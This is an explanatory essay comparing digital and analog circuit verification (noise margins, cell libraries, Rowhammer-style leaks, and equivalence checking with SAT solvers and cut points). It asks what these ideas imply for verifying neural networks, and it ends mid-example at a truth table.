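# Why digital chips can be formally verified and analog circuits mostly cannot, and what this predicts for neural networks

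## Digital and analog design, and what it means to verify a chip

A chip consists of transistors and wires on a piece of silicon. Engineers design digital and analog circuits differently. For a digital circuit, an engineer writes a description of what the circuit should do at each tick of a clock. Software turns the description into a drawing for the factory, and other software can prove that the resulting logic matches the description. A specialist designs an analog circuit mostly without proof, by picking an arrangement of components, setting the size of each one, laying them out, and simulating the result until it meets the requirements.

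The gap has lasted for decades, despite much work on automating analog design. It matters outside electronics because neural networks are also large systems of simple parts, and people would like to verify them. The properties that make digital circuits easy to verify and analog circuits hard may also affect which networks can be verified.

### The two design flows

A digital circuit treats every voltage as either 0 or 1. On a chip with a one-volt supply, 0.95 volts and 0.88 volts both count as 1, so the difference between them doesn't affect the rest of the computation. In an analog circuit, the voltage itself is the information. If a microphone amplifier puts out 0.88 volts instead of 0.95, its output is about 7 percent too low, and that error carries through to the sound the listener hears.

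Most large chips contain both digital and analog circuits. In *CAD for Analog/Mixed-Signal Integrated Circuits*, Alawieh, Budak and colleagues list the jobs that will stay analog even as more processing becomes digital: reading sensors, converting supply voltages, generating clocks, and sending and receiving radio signals. Sound and temperature are not digital, so a circuit has to convert them into zeros and ones.

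Digital design starts from a specification, a precise statement of what the chip must do. Engineers turn this into a description at the register-transfer level, or RTL. A register is a small memory that holds its value until the clock ticks, and RTL specifies the value each register takes at the next tick. For example, the RTL for a counter might set the count to zero if reset is on, and otherwise increase it by one if enable is on. The description doesn't include transistors or even logic gates.

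A logic synthesis program then translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of components and the connections between them. The components are standard cells, small circuit blocks such as an AND gate or a one-bit memory. Someone drew each cell once, simulated it transistor by transistor, and recorded its function, delay and power use in a library. The engineer who wrote the counter never needs to look inside a cell. Other programs place the cells in rows, distribute the clock and route the wires. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) describes checks at every stage of this flow, including whether signals arrive in time, whether the layout follows the factory's rules, and whether its wiring matches the netlist.

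Nearly all of this can be done without a person. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor*, gave an AI agent a 219-word requirements document for a small processor. Twelve hours later it had a finished layout that met its timing at 1.48 gigahertz, short of the 1.6 they had asked for. The agent wrote the RTL, and conventional open-source tools did the synthesis, placement and routing. The stages were not perfectly separate, since the agent used the timing of the finished layout to revise its design, but it could make those changes in the RTL and run the tools again.

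Analog design also has stages, and Alawieh and colleagues count five. The designer first divides a system requirement among blocks, so that a radio receiver's sensitivity becomes a noise limit for one amplifier and a gain for another. The designer then chooses a topology, the pattern in which transistors, resistors and capacitors connect, and sizes the devices. Even a simple two-stage amplifier has more than 40 parameters to set, including transistor widths and lengths, currents and capacitor values, and the goals of low power, high gain and high speed conflict. The circuit has to meet its targets at tens of "corners", which are combinations of conditions such as temperature, supply voltage and manufacturing variation. If it misses a target at one corner, it may not be obvious which device is responsible. The last two stages are layout and another round of simulation that includes the layout's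 electrical effects.

Much of the trouble appears in that last round. *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (Yoshioka, 2026) reports three attempts at the same analog-to-digital converter, a circuit that turns a voltage into a number. All three met the specification as schematics, but each lost between 8 and 13 decibels of signal quality when the simulation first included the real wiring. Noise and distortion grew roughly seven- to twentyfold relative to the signal. In one attempt, a tiny difference in stray capacitance between two wires, half a femtofarad, shifted a decision threshold by 20 millivolts. Wiring also delays digital signals, but the circuit still reads the correct value if the signal arrives before the clock tick.

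The designers in Yoshioka's experiment were AI agents. One of them, working from a sanitised older design, reached its final simulated checks with no human help. Analog design is therefore no longer always manual, though in practice it usually still is. The agents had to guess, simulate and repair repeatedly, as a human specialist does.

### Simulation, property checking and equivalence checking

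"Verifying" a digital design can mean at least three different things, and the differences matter for everything that follows.

Simulation means running a model of the design on chosen inputs and comparing its outputs with the right answers. The processor agent did this against Spike, a program that reproduces the official behaviour of that family of processors. In one test, the third value written to a register went to the wrong register. The agent found that the processor had executed the instruction after a jump, which it had already fetched but should have discarded. This is a typical success for simulation, and it depended on having a test program with a jump in the right place.

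No set of tests comes near covering every case. An adder for two 32-bit numbers has 2<sup>64</sup> possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take almost 600 years. In a circuit with registers, the output also depends on earlier inputs, which adds more cases to test. Engineers therefore track coverage, meaning which parts and behaviours of the design the tests have exercised, but Zheng and colleagues note that no single coverage measure can establish that verification is complete. Simulation is still the dominant method despite these limits.

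Property checking replaces the tests with a proof. The engineer writes down a property, for instance that two units never get control of a shared connection at the same moment:

for every allowed sequence of inputs and every time *t*, not (grant<sub>A</sub>(*t*) and grant<sub>B</sub>(*t*)).

A tool then tries to prove the property. If the property fails, the tool produces a counterexample trace. *NeuroAbs* (2026), a paper on speeding up such proofs, describes this trace as an illustration of how the design violates the property. The trace is often as useful as a proof, because the engineer can replay it. The tool may also run out of time. A design with 300 bits of memory has 2<sup>300</sup> conceivable states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Algorithms can often avoid checking these states one by one, but not always. Perhaps partly for this reason, engineers had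 used property checking in only 35 percent of designs in a 2022 survey of chip projects, which SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* summarises.

An equivalence checker tries to prove that two designs compute the same function. For designs *f* and *g* without memory, this means that *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every allowed input *x*. For designs with registers, the outputs must match at every clock tick for every allowed sequence of inputs. Usually one design is the RTL and the other is the netlist. Comparing them is useful because synthesis programs have bugs and engineers sometimes edit a netlist by hand late in a project. Engineers don't have to write a list of properties for the tool to check. However, *VeriInteresting* (2026), a study of AI-written hardware code, points out that the method needs a trusted reference design and more computation than simulation does.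 Tools limit the computation partly by finding cut points, which are internal signals that they can prove equal in both designs, and splitting the problem there.

Equivalence checking shows that the netlist matches the RTL, but not that the RTL is what the customer wanted. Suppose the customer wanted a counter that returns to zero after 99, and the engineer wrote one that returns to zero after 100. Synthesis will produce a netlist that also returns to zero after 100, and the tool will correctly prove the two equivalent. Property checking would catch the mistake only if somebody had written a property requiring the counter to return to zero after 99. Zheng and colleagues make a related point about AI-written assertions and proofs, which can pass every available check without capturing the whole intent of the design.

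In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5 percent of the respondents who work on custom chips reported that the first manufactured version was good enough for production, down from 14.4 percent in 2024. Logic and functional errors remain a major reason for remaking chips. The figure doesn't measure how well formal methods work, since respondents also blamed firmware, power, timing and security, and the study does not establish what caused the decline. The sample also leans towards hard cases, since Siemens EDA reports particularly strong participation from teams building processors and AI accelerators. Still, the claim that digital chips "can be formally verified" should be understood fairly narrowly. Tools can prove that the netlist is equivalent to the RTL and that the RTL has particular properties, but a chip that passes both checks may still not do what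 it is needed to do.

### Why analog is different, on the usual account

The common explanation for the gap is that analog design needs many more kinds of function, the functions interact more strongly, and the components are less ideal.

Analog circuits are more varied than digital ones. NAND gates alone can build any logic function, and a cell library adds other gates mainly for speed and efficiency. Amplifiers, filters, oscillators and voltage references have no such common unit, and each has its own measures of quality. Analog circuits also depend on more of a transistor's behavior. A transistor in a logic gate has to be clearly on or clearly off, but in an amplifier the exact curve relating its voltage to its current matters, as does anything that changes that curve. *OSIRIS* (2026), a paper on generating training data for analog design, similarly says that the work remains largely manual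 because the components are diverse and intricately connected, and because small changes can drastically alter what the circuit does.

Interaction probably matters most for verification. *PANDA* (2026), which presents a system for automating analog layout, contrasts the "standardized abstractions and clean stage interfaces" of digital flows with an analog process in which the designer must keep reconciling intent, device performance and layout. *AnalogMaster* (2026), another attempt at automation, argues that tuning any one step in isolation is insufficient because the dependencies run through the whole flow. The circuit itself has a similar electrical dependency, which engineers call loading, in which a block's behaviour changes with whatever the designer connects to its output.

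The common explanation usually addresses why analog design *tools* are less modular than digital ones. Modularity here means the degree to which people can understand and check a system's parts separately, because the parts interact only through declared interfaces. A difference in tools doesn't establish a difference in circuits, since analog tools might lag for other reasons, such as a smaller market or a shortage of examples to learn from. *AnalogMaster* credits recent progress with AI in digital design partly to large open datasets, which have nothing to do with how circuits behave. It is still reasonable to infer something about circuits from the tools, since a tool can handle a block alone only if the block behaves much the same alone as it does when connected to other blocks. But that inference needs the electrical details to support it.

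The step from circuits to neural networks is a second inference, and a longer one.

### What a neural network would need

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and passes it through a series of layers. The simplest kind of layer computes *h* = φ(*Wx* + *b*), where *x* is the incoming list, *W* is a table of weights, *b* is a list of further constants, and φ is a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers in *h* are the layer's activations, and each is the output of one "neuron". The next layer takes *h* as its input. Engineers choose the number and form of the layers, but training sets the weights. During training, a program repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error, and adjusts all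 the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it.

Such a network normally runs on digital chips and is not literally an analog circuit. In the kind just described, the layer that receives another layer's output does not affect that output. Any likeness to an analog circuit must come from what training does with the weights.

A trained neural network has no counterpart to a digital chip's RTL, the source text that an equivalence checker compares the netlist with. Olah, in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, compares training with ordinary programming, where people write source code and a compiler turns it into machine instructions. Training goes from an objective straight to the weights, and "there was never anything like source code in the middle".

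The question is whether trained networks have counterparts to the cell, the RTL and the cut point. The counterpart to a cell would be a part that does the same job wherever it occurs, so that someone could study it once and rely on the result. The counterpart to the RTL would be a readable description of what the network computes, exact enough to check the weights against. The counterpart to a cut point would be an internal quantity that two networks can be shown to share, so that a comparison between them could be split there.

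Modularity may not be the right thing to look for first. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah treats a network's weights as a compiled program and its activations as the program's variables. Olah argues that modularity only makes such a program easier to understand, while understanding it at all requires splitting the activations into features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, each with its own meaning. A program written as one giant function would be unpleasant to read, but Olah thinks one whose memory did not divide into meaningful variables would be far worse.

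## Why a logic gate behaves the same in every circuit

Whether or not a neural network needs modularity, a digital chip has it, and the reasons are physical. A synthesis program can use the same NAND gate a million times in one netlist, and nobody simulates the transistors of each copy again. That is safe only if the gate does the same thing in all million places. Five conditions for separate checking together make it so:

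1. No loading. Connecting something to a part's output does not change how the part behaves.
2. One-way signals. A part affects the parts after it, and they do not affect it in return.
3. Restoration. Each part removes small errors from its input, so that errors do not build up.
4. One function per part. A part does one job, so a short description covers everything the rest of the system relies on.
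5. Interaction only at declared interfaces. Parts affect each other only through the connections that the design lists.

The simplest logic gate, an inverter, outputs a 1 when its input is 0 and a 0 when its input is 1. In most current chips, it consists of two transistors that act as switches. One can connect the output to the power supply, and the other can connect it to ground. The input voltage determines which transistor conducts, so it only selects whether the output voltage comes from the supply or from ground.

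### Noise margins and restoration

*L02*, an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on the digital abstraction, starts with an analog system that fails. The system passes a picture, encoded as voltages from 0 for black to 1 for white, through a row of blocks. Some blocks copy the voltage *V* and others invert it to 1 − *V*. With an even number of inverting blocks, the picture should come out unchanged, but it comes out slightly blurred because every real block adds a small error. No later block can remove the error, because *V* + ε is also a valid voltage that represents a slightly different picture.

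Digital signalling avoids this by declaring some voltages invalid. A wire may carry a clear 0 or a clear 1, and the range between them has no meaning. One pair of limits is not enough, though. If a gate could send a 0 at exactly the highest voltage that the next gate must accept as a 0, the slightest noise on the wire would push it over. Engineers therefore hold outputs to tighter limits than inputs, which takes four voltages, as MIT CSAIL's *Recap*, a lecture slide, sets out:

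- *V*<sub>OL</sub>, the highest voltage a gate may output as a 0
- *V*<sub>IL</sub>, the highest voltage a gate must accept as a 0
- *V*<sub>IH</sub>, the lowest voltage a gate must accept as a 1
- *V*<sub>OH</sub>, the lowest voltage a gate may output as a 1

The differences between what gates may send and what they must accept are the noise margins:

NM<sub>L</sub> = *V*<sub>IL</sub> − *V*<sub>OL</sub>

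NM<sub>H</sub> = *V*<sub>OH</sub> − *V*<sub>IH</sub>

Suppose the four voltages are 0.4, 0.8, 2.0 and 2.4 volts. Then NM<sub>L</sub> = 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 volts and NM<sub>H</sub> = 2.4 − 2.0 = 0.4 volts. Noise can shift a wire's voltage by up to 0.4 volts in either direction and the next gate will still get the right bit.

In a chain of 20 buffers, which are gates that output the same bit they receive, a disturbance of 0.1 volts at each stage does not accumulate. The first buffer outputs a 0 at no more than 0.4 volts, which reaches the second buffer at no more than 0.5 volts. That is well below the limit of 0.8, so the second buffer must also output no more than 0.4 volts, and the same holds for every later buffer. In a chain of 20 analog stages with a gain of one, each stage reproduces its input voltage, including the error. If all the disturbances push the same way, the output is off by 20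 × 0.1 = 2 volts, which is the whole distance between a 0 and a 1 in this example. Independent random disturbances would partly cancel, but the typical error would still be about √20 × 0.1 ≈ 0.45 volts.

The argument about the 20 buffers depends only on the properties of one gate and one wire, so it applies equally well to 20 million gates. The protection fails abruptly, however, when a disturbance is too large. A disturbance of 0.5 volts can raise a 0 to 0.9 volts, and then the next gate's output is no longer guaranteed. That gate may output the opposite bit, whereas an analog stage would only have become a little less accurate.

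A device needs a nonlinear response to restore a signal. When the input of one of these buffers rises from 0.8 to 2.0 volts, its output has to rise from 0.4 or less to 2.4 or more. The output changes by at least 2 volts while the input changes by 1.2, so the gain must exceed 1 somewhere in between. It can't exceed 1 everywhere, because the output has to stay within the same range as the input, so the response must be steep in the middle and flatter elsewhere. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, this rules out circuits made only of linear devices such as resistors, capacitors and inductors. An analog amplifier's output, by contrast, should usually be proportional to its input, so the amplifier scales errors in the input along with the signal.

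Engineers choose the four voltages from a device's measured response. The inverter in the MIT lecture never outputs less than 0.5 volts, and it gets that low only when its input is above 3 volts. So *V*<sub>OL</sub> has to be at least 0.5, and 3 is a reasonable choice for *V*<sub>IH</sub>. A margin of 0.5 volts then gives *V*<sub>IL</sub> = 1 and *V*<sub>OH</sub> = 3.5. The measured curve satisfies these too, so the device is usable as a gate.

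A component is "combinational" if it accepts and produces valid digital levels, has a table giving its output for every combination of inputs, and has a stated maximum delay. A circuit made of combinational components is itself combinational, provided that every input connects to exactly one source and no path loops back on itself. An engineer can work out the circuit's table without measuring any voltages, by looking up each component's output in order, starting from the inputs. The circuit's maximum delay is the largest total delay along any path.

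### Loading, one-way signals and the clock

A gate's truth table would be of little use if connecting the gate to other components changed its behavior. Most electrical devices lower the voltage of their source when they draw current from it, which is why a car's headlights dim when the starter motor runs.

A logic gate's input draws almost no steady current, because a thin insulator separates it from the path the transistor's current takes. The input voltage controls that current through its electric field. The input therefore has a very high impedance, meaning that a given voltage drives very little current into it, while the output of the gate before it has a low impedance. In *Physical Limits to Modularity*, Daniel Whitney (2005) puts the ratio of the receiving gate's input impedance to the driving gate's output impedance at perhaps six or seven orders of magnitude, though he words it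 as output to input. With a ratio of a million, connecting the receiver lowers the driver's voltage by about one part in a million, which is negligible next to a noise margin.

The insulator also makes signals one-way, to a good approximation. A gate's output bit depends on its input, but isn't changed by the next gate. A simulator can therefore compute the gates' outputs in order, instead of solving for all the voltages in the circuit at once.

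Loading still slows a gate down, but it doesn't change the gate's logic function. Each input has to take on a little charge before its voltage changes, so a gate that drives ten inputs takes longer to do this than a gate that drives one. Cell libraries list the delay for different loads. Where one output would have to drive too many inputs, designers can insert amplifiers, which Whitney says take some space and power and add some delay.

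The clock makes most of these variations in delay harmless. Registers change only at a tick, so wrong intermediate values at the gates between ticks have no effect. Suppose the slowest path between two registers takes 0.8 nanoseconds, and a register needs its input to be steady for 0.05 nanoseconds before the tick. A clock that ticks once per nanosecond leaves 0.15 nanoseconds to spare. If a heavy load adds 0.1 nanoseconds of delay, the register still gets the right value and passes it on at the usual time, so the delay doesn't carry over into the next cycle. This is a form of restoration in time, and it is why RTL can describe a design using only its register values at each tick.

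### Cell libraries and the Mead-Conway rules

To design with these facts, engineers need a reliable record of them, which a cell library provides. For each cell, the library holds the function, delay, power use, noise data, transistor netlist and layout. The layouts have a fixed height so that tools can line them up in rows with power and ground running alongside. A library usually has several versions of the same gate, some faster and some smaller.

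Whitney describes making the library as a separate stage of design that comes before the design of any particular chip. This stage includes developing the manufacturing process for the cells, which alone can take dozens or hundreds of people and millions of dollars. In the next stage, designers combine cells into systems and simulate each system by combining the simulations of its cells.

The library comes with design rules, such as a minimum wire width. Designers who follow them can be reasonably confident that the factory can make the chip. For components to be checked separately, the rules must also preserve each component's function, as Whitney adds in a footnote. Otherwise, he writes, engineers have to check the finished system for malfunctioning components. He expects such checks to become more necessary as designs pack components more tightly.

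By Whitney's account, only an experienced electrical engineer could design a chip with many transistors before the late 1970s. The engineer designed each logic element anew, often to fit the space available. Carver Mead and Lynn Conway's textbook *Introduction to VLSI Systems* then showed how to build chips from proven library elements and design rules. (VLSI, or very-large-scale integration, puts a very large number of transistors on one chip.) Even university students could produce working designs this way.

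A standard cell keeps its shape wherever a designer puts it, even where a different shape would fit better. Whitney reports that chips built from standard cells took up more space than those that engineers had optimised by hand. A larger chip costs more in silicon and is also more likely to catch a damaging speck of dirt during manufacturing, so a smaller share of the chips work.

Whitney thought these drawbacks had more or less ended a "golden age" of chip design by about 1990. Advanced processors had so many elements that designers could no longer spare the wasted space, and working with closely spaced wires again required people who understood currents and fields. This was too pessimistic, at least for logic, because software now does much of the electrical checking that Whitney expected engineers to do. The AI agent that produced a processor layout in twelve hours, for example, worked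 from RTL with conventional tools.

### Whitney's comparison with machines

Whitney (2006), whose main subject is mechanical design, describes a 1989 research proposal in *Constraints*, a set of lecture slides. The Draper laboratory had proposed to DARPA, the US defence research agency, a study of how complex products such as missile seeker heads and Polaroid cameras are designed. DARPA told them to "get smart" and do mechanical design the way people design chips. Whitney and his colleagues argued, unsuccessfully, that the two were fundamentally different.

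Whitney's figures support DARPA's point about productivity. About 300 people could bring a microprocessor with 3 million parts to full production in three years, while a car with about 10,000 parts took 750 to 1,500 people around four years. In 1980, Whitney and his son had built a small calculator with parts from Radio Shack, and their biggest problem had been plugging in the chips without bending their legs. He wondered how a mechanical engineer could build a computer at all.

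Whitney attributes the difference to the fact that chips process information, while machines process power. A chip needs some power to represent its 0s and 1s, but the amount doesn't matter as long as the logic is correct. Designers can therefore use the enormous impedance ratio that prevents loading, even though it would be a terrible way to transfer energy. A turbine, however, has to deliver its energy to the propeller. Whitney estimates that with a chip's impedance ratio, a house-sized turbine could drive a propeller no bigger than a small cooling fan. Engineers have to match the impedances of the turbine and propeller instead, which makes the behavior of each depend on the other.

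Power also makes side effects harder to contain. In a machine, vibration and heat can carry power comparable to the main function's. Engineers must balance a jet engine's rotor to within 0.01 percent or it will explode, whereas a five-volt logic circuit reads any input between 0 and 0.5 volts as a 0.

The remaining difference is how many jobs each part does. A logic element performs one logical function and doesn't have to support its neighbours or hold liquid. The case of a car's transmission keeps the shafts and gears aligned, carries the drive load, contains the oil and reduces noise. In the slides, Whitney sketches a modular alternative with a frame for the shafts, a plastic membrane for the oil and foam for the noise. No designer would want it, because a single casting does all these jobs with less space and weight. But anyone who changes the casting to make it quieter has to check that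 it still holds the gears in place. Neural networks may save neurons in a similar way through superposition, in which features share neurons. Chip designers accept the extra area of single-function parts because testing all the interactions among so many parts would be a far greater burden.

This argument compares chips with mechanical systems, so its conclusion doesn't carry over unchanged to analog circuits. Power can't be what separates digital circuits from analog ones, because many analog circuits run on microwatts, far less than a processor, and are still hard to check part by part. Whitney also groups analog electronics with digital, as something that replaced mechanical signal processors.

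A more general version of the argument seems to carry over. A side effect matters when it is large compared with the smallest meaningful difference. That difference is a large fraction of the supply voltage in a logic gate, but it may be a millivolt or less in an analog-to-digital converter, which is why half a femtofarad of stray capacitance was enough to disrupt one of Yoshioka's designs.

### Where the separation leaks

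Real chips meet the five conditions only approximately. Two wires that run side by side act as a small capacitor, so a change on one disturbs the other even though the netlist shows no connection between them, an effect called crosstalk. If a fifth of a wire's capacitance is to its neighbour, and the neighbour jumps by 1 volt, the wire can briefly jump by up to 0.2 volts. The noise margin may absorb this, and moving the wires apart reduces it. But if both wires switch at once, the disturbance also makes the signal arrive earlier or later, so timing tools must account for which wires are neighbours.

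Heat lets parts of a chip affect each other without a wire between them, and Whitney calls it a classic example of an interaction across an undefined interface. A chip gives off more power per unit of area as clock frequency rises and devices shrink, and by 2005 Whitney considered heat removal the main barrier to more capable chips. A busy block warms the blocks around it, and a lecture from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, lists temperature differences among the causes of threshold voltage shifts. Engineers usually respond by checking a design at the hottest and coldest temperatures they expect. The blocks still affect each other, but within limits that the checks have covered.

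Another leak occurs where parts of a chip run on different clocks. A signal from one part can change at the very moment when a register in another part samples it. The register may then get stuck between 0 and 1, a condition called metastability. It will settle eventually, but there is no fixed limit on how long that takes. The chance that it is still undecided falls exponentially with time, and the average time between failures is roughly

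MTBF = *e*<sup>*t*/τ</sup> / (*T*<sub>w</sub> × *f*<sub>clock</sub> × *f*<sub>data</sub>)

where *t* is the time allowed for settling, τ and *T*<sub>w</sub> are constants of the register, and the two frequencies are those of the clock and of changes in the signal. Suppose both constants are 20 picoseconds, the clock runs at 1 gigahertz, and the signal changes 100 million times a second. With half a nanosecond to settle, the circuit fails about every ten hours. With a full nanosecond it fails about once in 80 million years. Designers therefore often pass such a signal through two registers in a row, which gives the first one nearly a full cycle to settle. Failures become extremely rare but never impossible, and ordinary RTL simulation doesn't show them, because it does not model a voltage that hovers between 0 and 1.

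The best-known exception is Rowhammer, which affects DRAM, the main memory in nearly all computers. A DRAM cell stores a bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the system reads each row of cells and writes it back at full strength, typically every 64 milliseconds. Because this refresh restores the charge only at intervals, small disturbances can add up in between, much as they do in the chain of analog stages.

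Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, showed that an ordinary program can deliberately make small electrical disturbances in memory add up until bits flip. Their program repeatedly reads two addresses in different rows of the same memory bank, clearing them from the processor's cache each time so that every read reaches the DRAM. This forces the memory to keep opening and closing the two rows. The changing voltage on each row's control wire makes some cells in nearby rows leak charge faster. When the program read only one address, that row stayed open and no bits flipped.

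Kim and colleagues found errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, including all those made in 2012 or 2013. In the worst case, 139,000 accesses were enough to cause an error. At about 50 nanoseconds each, they take 7 milliseconds, a ninth of the time between refreshes. Programmers assume that reading memory changes nothing and that writing changes only the address written to, and these errors violate both assumptions. A proof about a processor's RTL would not normally reveal the errors, because it relies on a model of memory in which both assumptions hold.

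Mutlu and Kim's retrospective, *RowHammer*, calls the Rowhammer flaw a prime and perhaps the first example of a circuit-level failure causing a practical and widespread security vulnerability. Manufacturers have since added defences, with limited success. *Phoenix* (Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues, 2026) flipped bits in all 15 DDR5 memory devices tested, and gained full control of a computer with default settings in as little as 109 seconds. Graphics cards are vulnerable too. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) used bit flips to make another user's neural network less accurate. Nvidia recommended error correction as a defence, but researchers in Toronto got past it on four models of card in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*.

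Rowhammer reaches only a few rows on either side of the row being accessed. In *ColumnDisturb*, Yüksel, Olgun and colleagues (2025) found a second path, along vertical wires that many rows share, through which one row can disturb cells in as many as 3,072 rows. The effect appeared in chips from all three major manufacturers and was worse in newer chips. In one module, bits flipped after 63.6 milliseconds, just inside the standard refresh window. Refreshing all rows more often would help, but Yüksel and colleagues estimate that this would cut system throughput by 42.1 percent and raise energy use by 67.5 percent. Refreshing only the vulnerable rows more often would avoid about 70 percent of the lost throughput.

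Undeclared interactions like these are also hard to model. The leading physical simulation of an attack from both sides of a row predicted only flips from 1 to 0, while real chips showed flips in both directions. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) reproduced both, twelve years after Kim and colleagues published their results. This required modeling the different distances from the cell to the two control wires and the uneven distribution of defects that trap charge.

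## How digital designs are simulated and proved equivalent

As long as disturbances such as crosstalk stay within the noise margins, an engineer can ignore a digital circuit's voltages and treat the circuit as logic functions joined by wires. A simulator computes the outputs of those functions for particular inputs. An equivalence checker covers all possible inputs at once, which in the worst case is infeasible for a large chip.

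### Event-driven simulation

At any moment, most signals in a circuit are not changing, so recalculating every gate would waste time. An event-driven simulator keeps a list of upcoming signal changes, called events, in time order. It takes the earliest event, updates that signal, and recalculates only the gates that the signal feeds. If a gate's output is about to change, the simulator schedules that change as an event after the gate's delay.

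Suppose an AND gate receives a signal *a* and, from an inverter, NOT *a*. Its output should always be 0. Suppose also that the inverter has a delay of 20 picoseconds and the AND gate has a delay of 10. When *a* rises from 0 to 1 at time 0, the inverter's output is still 1, so both of the AND gate's inputs are 1 and the simulator schedules an output of 1 at 10 picoseconds. At 20 picoseconds the inverter's output falls, and the simulator schedules a return to 0 at 30. The result is a 20-picosecond pulse, which is harmless unless a register samples it. When engineers simulate RTL, they usually leave out such delays and compute only the values at each clock tick, which is much faster.

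Simulators can also run many tests at once. A 64-bit processor can pack a signal's values from 64 tests into one word, so a single AND instruction simulates an AND gate in all 64 tests. Even then, simulators can cover only a tiny fraction of the 2<sup>64</sup> input pairs of a 32-bit adder. If a bug appears only when one 32-bit input has one particular value, a million random tests have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of triggering it. Engineers also write tests for unusual cases, but bugs are often in cases that nobody thought of.

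### Turning equivalence into a search

To compare two circuits, an equivalence checker first joins them into a single circuit called a miter. Mishchenko, Chatterjee and colleagues, in *Improvements to Combinational Equivalence Checking*, describe the construction. The tool connects the inputs that have the same name, so both circuits always receive the same values. It feeds each pair of matching outputs into an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and combines the XOR gates with an OR. For circuits *f* and *g* with outputs numbered 1 to *k*, the miter computes

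*m*(*x*) = (*f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) XOR *g*<sub>1</sub>(*x*)) OR … OR (*f*<sub>*k*</sub>(*x*) XOR *g*<sub>*k*</sub>(*x*)).

The circuits are equivalent if and only if *m*(*x*) is 0 for every *x*, so the tool searches for an *x* for which *m*(*x*) is 1.

The search is a job for a SAT solver, a program that takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. (SAT is short for satisfiability.) The formula is a list of clauses that must all hold, and each gate contributes a few. An AND gate with inputs *a* and *b* and output *c* becomes three clauses:

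(NOT *c* OR *a*), (NOT *c* OR *b*), (*c* OR NOT *a* OR NOT *b*).

One more clause requires the miter's output to be 1. If the solver finds a solution, the input values in that solution are a counterexample. If the solver proves that there is no solution, the circuits are equivalent.

Most solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver tries a value for one variable and derives the other values that follow from it. When it reaches a contradiction, it adds a clause that forbids the combination of choices that caused it. One such clause can rule out an enormous number of cases.

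In general, though, checking equivalence is coNP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as showing that an arbitrary logical formula can never be true. A formula can never be true exactly when its circuit is equivalent to one that always outputs 0, so a fast equivalence checker for all circuits could also quickly determine whether any formula can be true. Nobody has found an algorithm that does this in polynomial time, meaning time limited by some fixed power of the formula's size.

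The miter described so far has no memory. For a design with registers, the tool usually pairs each register in the RTL with one in the netlist. It then treats register outputs as extra inputs to the logic, and register inputs as extra outputs. If both designs start with the same register values and their logic always computes the same outputs, including the next register values, the designs match at every clock tick. This splits one large comparison into many smaller comparisons of logic without memory. The method fails if synthesis has moved or removed registers, and the tool then needs slower methods that follow the designs over several ticks.

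### Cut points and false negatives

Equivalence checking is usually practical because a synthesis program made one circuit from the other through many small changes, most of which left most signals unchanged. *Robust Boolean Reasoning for Equivalence Checking and Functional Property Verification* (Kuehlmann, Paruthi and colleagues, 2002) points out that a miter contains many substructures twice, once from each design. Each design also contains duplication of its own, and the paper reports that in industrial designs, 30 to 50 percent of the gates that software generates from RTL are redundant.

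The simplest way to use this is structural hashing. The tool rewrites both circuits as AND gates and inverters, and builds the miter from the inputs towards the outputs. Before adding an AND gate, it checks a table for an existing gate with the same two inputs, and reuses it if there is one. If the two circuits are exact copies, the tool finds an existing gate for every gate in the second copy, and the miter reduces to a signal XORed with itself, which is 0.

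Without such a step, a SAT solver can have difficulty even with exact copies. In *Clausal Equivalence Sweeping* (Biere, Fazekas and colleagues, 2024), the solver Kissat was run on 324 miters, each comparing a circuit with a copy of itself, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per miter. Kissat solved 296 miters with two techniques for finding equal signals turned off, and all 324 with both turned on.

Hashing finds only equal structure, and synthesis changes structure. Where two internal signals have different gates behind them but always carry the same value, the tool can use them as a cut point and split the proof there. Burch and Singhal, who worked on combining verification methods in the late 1990s, give the rule that justifies the split. If

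*f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) = *g*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) for all *x*, and

*f*<sub>2</sub>(*y*, *z*) = *g*<sub>2</sub>(*y*, *z*) for all *y* and *z*,

then *f*<sub>2</sub>(*f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*), *z*) = *g*<sub>2</sub>(*g*<sub>1</sub>(*x*), *z*) for all *x* and *z*.

Here *f*<sub>1</sub> and *g*<sub>1</sub> are the parts of the two circuits before the cut, *f*<sub>2</sub> and *g*<sub>2</sub> are the parts after it, and *y* is the signal at the cut. If *x* has 20 bits, *y* has one and *z* has 19, the whole circuit has 39 inputs and about 550 billion input combinations. Each half has 20 inputs, so checking both halves takes only about 2.1 million combinations. A real tool would not list the combinations, but the cut can shrink the solver's search just as much.

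The rule is stricter than necessary because it requires *f*<sub>2</sub> and *g*<sub>2</sub> to agree on every value of *y*, including values that the earlier logic can never produce. Suppose two designs both compute *y*<sub>1</sub> = *a* AND *b* and *y*<sub>2</sub> = *a* OR *b*, but one then outputs *y*<sub>1</sub> XOR *y*<sub>2</sub> and the other outputs *y*<sub>2</sub> AND NOT *y*<sub>1</sub>.

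| *a* | *b* | *y*<sub>1</sub> | *y*<sub>2</sub> | *y*<sub>1</sub> XOR *y*<sub>2</sub> | *y*<sub>2</sub> AND NOT *y*<sub>1</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

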